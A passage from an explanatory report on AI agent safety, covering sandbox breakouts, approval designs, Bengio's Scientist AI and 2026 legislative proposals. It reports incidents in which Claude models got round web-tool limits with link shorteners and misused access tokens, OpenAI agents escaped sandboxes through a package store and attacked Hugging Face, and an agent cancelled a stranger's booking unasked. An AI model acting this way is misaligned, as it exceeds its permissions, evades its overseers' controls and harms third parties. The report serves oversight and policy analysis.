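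The rule also takes a lot of work to apply across a whole company. In April 2026, Anthropic began reducing the number of people and programs with standing access to customer data and to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features, in most cases until early summer. But the company acknowledges that it overlooked its evaluations in this effort, especially those that outside companies ran.

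#### Anthropic's internet cut

In August, after disclosing the first break-ins, Anthropic asked outside testers to run cybersecurity tests in a sealed sandbox connected only to the model. It also asked them to have the model try to escape before a test, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and to confirm that each task has a solution.

Testers should also now write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". A faulty sandbox can make the old statement false, as happened in the break-ins, but the new instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. Anthropic allowed exceptions where a test needed the internet, if testers could reliably detect and stop a model that went beyond its task.

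In October, Anthropic extended the restrictions to live internet access across its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had also misused ordinary websites. The Tribune reports that models had used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web tools, and access tokens to obtain data that websites charge for. Anthropic moved some public tests offline and dropped others. It will keep the restrictions until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

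Anthropic itself will judge when it has met that condition, but it seems to be applying a demanding standard. It restricted access even though its new blocking tools had already stopped every known case in tests. That is sensible, because stopping known cases is weak evidence that the tools will stop the next workaround.

An offline test cannot show how an agent behaves on a live website with logins, forms and unexpected errors, where many customers will use it. The restrictions also do not cover customers' own agents. Other work loses less without live access, as when OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof using a stored copy of the internet.

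Partial cuts to an agent's access give less protection than they appear to. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through the package store, the one service the company had left open.

### Asking a person only about irreversible actions

Under approval by consequence, an agent freely takes actions it can undo, but waits for a person's approval before a payment, a permanent deletion, a publication or anything else it can't undo. This could greatly reduce approval fatigue. About 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's study appeared irreversible, so an agent that took 300 actions a day would ask for approval two or three times, which is few enough for its owner to read each request carefully. If the software that sorts the actions missed one irreversible action in ten, one would go ahead without approval about every four days, though most of those would probably be harmless.

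Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, propose a more graded system. Before a consequential action, separate models and ordinary software estimate its effects and check that the agent has the right target and the necessary permission. The harness can then allow the action, add restrictions, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback, so people would not have to settle every doubtful case.

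It can be hard to tell which actions are reversible. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his OpenClaw agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man had not asked for that and immediately told the agent to undo it, but it could not restore the booking.

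Cancelling a booking normally looks reversible, because the person who cancelled can book again. In this case, the agent could remove a stranger's place but not restore it. A rule that classified actions only by type could have allowed this cancellation. Requiring approval for any action that affects someone other than the owner would have caught it, as long as the harness could identify whose booking it was.

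The rule also handles leaks poorly. Opening a private file changes nothing, so it counts as reversible. But once the text is in the prompt, the agent may reveal it in a web address, and nobody can undo that. Approval by consequence therefore works best when combined with limits on access.

Developers can also make more actions reversible. A mail program can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a storage service can keep deleted files for a month. A daily spending limit caps the loss from payments, though it doesn't make them reversible.

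The main drawback of requiring a person's approval before irreversible actions is delay. A few minutes' wait is often harmless, but an agent that needs approval at midnight may have to wait until morning. The agent also saves people little effort under this rule if most of its work is irreversible. If its job is to answer customers' emails, a person would have to approve nearly every message.

### Stopping short of full autonomy

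Mitchell and colleagues would allow agents at every level except the top of their scale, where a model writes and runs its own code. They base this on a review of 14 values, including privacy and accuracy. They conclude that more autonomy increases the risks for nine of these values and creates both risks and opportunities for the other five, such as efficiency and relevance.

Mitchell and colleagues' clearest reason for opposing only the highest level of autonomy is security. At lower levels, developers decide what functions the agent has, so they can leave out any way of contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create functions its developers never considered. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing several warning systems.

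#### Does risk rise at every level?

Moving up a level on the scale does not necessarily increase risk. A pipeline that lets the model set a doubtful paper aside for the researcher is one level above a pipeline that writes every model reply into the table. The model has a little more control, but the result is probably safer.

The scale also does not account for access, so a lower-level agent with a bank login can be more dangerous than a higher-level agent that writes its own code in a sealed sandbox. The claim that risk rises with autonomy is most convincing when comparing agents with the same access and task.

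How much the proposal gives up depends on whether it covers every agent that writes and runs its own code, or only those that do so "beyond predefined constraints". The first reading would rule out Codex, Claude Code and the agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that they found no clear benefit in fully autonomous agents. If that term covers all agents that write and run their own code, the claim would be hard to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026.

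If an agent in a sandbox counts as constrained, the proposal gives up much less. But it would then have allowed the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they started out in sandboxes. The proposal's value would depend on whether the constraints hold, and the paper calls for better ways to verify that they do.

#### Does the argument account for human error?

Mitchell and colleagues give human error little weight. They acknowledge that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make people inconsistent, and they mention the view that AI could compensate for human mistakes. They respond that people should always keep some control, but they do not compare the harm people prevent with the harm they cause.

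A reviewer can cause more mistakes than they prevent, as a calculation with partly invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent gets 1% of 10,000 actions wrong, and a reviewer catches 13.6% of the errors, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command. The reviewer prevents about 14 errors. If the reviewer also wrongly blocks one in 500 of the 9,900 correct actions, that adds about 20 new ones.

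However, blocking a correct action often causes only a delay, while one of the 14 prevented errors might have destroyed a database. Human control is therefore easier to justify for rare decisions with severe consequences, such as how to respond to a missile warning, than for routine steps. People can also keep control without reviewing each step if they set the agent's limits and can stop it.

### Building a system that only predicts

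Yoshua Bengio wants the most capable models to have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would develop theories that explain its data and use them to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build it.

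They suggest that Scientist AI could help researchers, check agents' actions, and help people develop more capable AI more safely. In the search for a liver fibrosis drug, for example, it might estimate the probability that each candidate reduces scarring and predict an experiment's result. Scientists would choose the experiment and carry it out. This kind of help would be compatible with Hosseini's argument for keeping people in charge of research.

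#### How it would learn

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that current models can acquire unwanted goals both from imitating text by people who have goals of their own and from later training that rewards answers users approve of.

To avoid the first problem, developers would label the training data so that the system can distinguish facts from claims. If a company states that its product is safe, the data would record only that the company said so on a certain date. The system would judge separately, from all the evidence, whether the product is safe.

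Training would never reward the proposed Scientist AI for the effects of its answers. If a model earned a reward whenever its published election forecast came true, it might learn to publish forecasts that influence voters. The Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of data, so it could not improve its score by changing the world.

The aim of training is to approximate the Bayesian posterior *P*(*y* | *x*, *D*), the probability that a statement *y* is true given the context *x* and the data *D*. This probability takes into account how plausible each explanation was beforehand and how well it fits the data.

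#### How it would check an agent

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for deciding whether to release an answer. The system estimates the probability *p* of a specified harm with and without the release, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by a set amount or more. The same comparison can apply to an agent's actions.

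For example, if the chance of harm is 0.1% without an action and 1% with it, the action raises the odds about tenfold, so a system set to block anything that at least doubles the odds would stop it. Someone still has to define the harm and choose the threshold.

The rule assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, but in a hospital, withholding a warning could be more dangerous than giving it. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need separate analysis.

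#### How strong is the safety argument?

The main result in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even with the check in place:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly generated, untrained predictors are grouped by similar scores on the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

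In the 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio uses the board game Go to explain why *R* should be tiny. If a player needs about 100 good moves in a row and only one move in 100 is good, random play would succeed with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A predictor that deceived people into allowing a catastrophe would similarly have to give many coordinated false answers.

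But computers do learn to win at Go, because training rewards them for winning. A tiny *R* is therefore not enough, and *C* must also be small. Keeping *C* small depends on removing every reward for influencing the world. Bengio and colleagues call this a strong requirement that is difficult to verify from a model's behaviour. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions.

The result does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, prompt injection or the safety of agents built on the predictor. The paper sets requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but gives no finished method for it. When asked in the 2025 talk what might be hardest, Bengio said the statements the system uses in its explanations might drift from their ordinary meaning.

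LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with one that checks other AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will help pay for researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin. Outsiders will need a working system to test whether LawZero's approach predicts as well as the leading models and how often it blocks harmless actions.

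#### Will people connect it to actions anyway?

People will almost certainly turn a Scientist AI into an agent. As with Karnofsky's tools, a programmer could do this with a program that carries out the AI's answers and reports the results back to it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent this. LawZero is also researching extensions that can act, and Bengio calls the predictor a building block for safe agents.

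The design would still change where an agent's goals come from. People would write the goals into ordinary program code, which others could inspect, and the predictor would check each consequential action. This might prevent the habits that OpenAI's agents seem to have learned in training, such as treating restrictions as obstacles.

A badly chosen goal would remain dangerous. A program that searched for the action most likely to pass ExploitGym might still select an attack on Hugging Face, and the predictor would then have to recognise the harm. Anyone who controlled the code could also remove the check.

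If people use Scientist AI only to answer questions, they give up much of the labor savings that make companies want agents. Using it to check agents preserves more of those savings but keeps the agents in use.

### Laws and official guidance

The Hugging Face break-in prompted several proposals in the United States, but Congress had passed none of the bills in this table by late November 2026. The details come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026):

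| Bill | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and the government could order them to | Introduced 23 July; in a House committee in late November |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers must publish safety information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews | Introduced 23 July; in a House committee in September |
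| Stop Rogue AI Act | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write guidelines for controlling agents | Announced 9 September; not yet introduced a week later |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to train. An operator offering such a system to others would be covered only if it had earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order them to slow a system or shut it down, and defying an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day.

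The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began in a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

A shutdown power is also useful only once somebody notices the problem, and OpenAI took eight days to notice. A shutdown order could interrupt every hospital or business that relied on the model. The case for the power is that an emergency could justify that disruption, and that the government should not have to rely on a company to act against its own commercial interest.

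Reporting rules could shorten the delay. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a separate bill that would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Such a rule would limit how long a company could keep incidents to itself, though it would not make the company look for them.

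#### Rules for developers and for agents

The FRONTIER Act would put the heaviest duties on companies that train the largest models and the lightest on those that only use other companies' AI. That suits risks that come from the model itself, but it does less about the risks created when a business gives an ordinary model access to customer records and a payment login.

As introduced, the bill would also give developers one set of rules to follow, but states would lose the power to add certain requirements of their own. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that offer more protection, though revised text had not appeared by late November.

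The Stop Rogue AI Act deals more directly with the everyday problems of agents. NIST's guidelines would cover how organisations should keep track of their agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide which uses are acceptable. NIST had already begun work on agent standards in February. Guidelines are quicker to revise than a law, but organisations can usually ignore them unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding.

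In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its purpose, such as selecting job applicants. The rule might therefore not cover a general assistant with its owner's email and bank login, even though that assistant has more access than many systems the rule does cover.

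#### The call for a safety pact

On 4 September, three state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that independent third parties would verify compliance. Each lawmaker had written an AI safety law for their state. They proposed the pact because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, but they said it should not replace government action.

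A pact could reduce the pressure on each company to release an agent before a rival does. Anthropic had already said in August that it wanted a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. But companies could refuse to join, and competitors that agree to slow down may face questions under competition law. The agreement that President Trump and technology leaders signed that month relies on companies to police themselves, so it lacks the outside verification the lawmakers wanted.

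Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown and argued in September that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN.

#### A ban on superintelligence

The strictest proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. According to a summary of the plan quoted by WLRN, this includes systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Because this definition depends on what a system can do, whether or not it acts on its own, a sufficiently capable Scientist AI could be illegal even if it only answered questions, while a weaker agent with broad access would remain legal.
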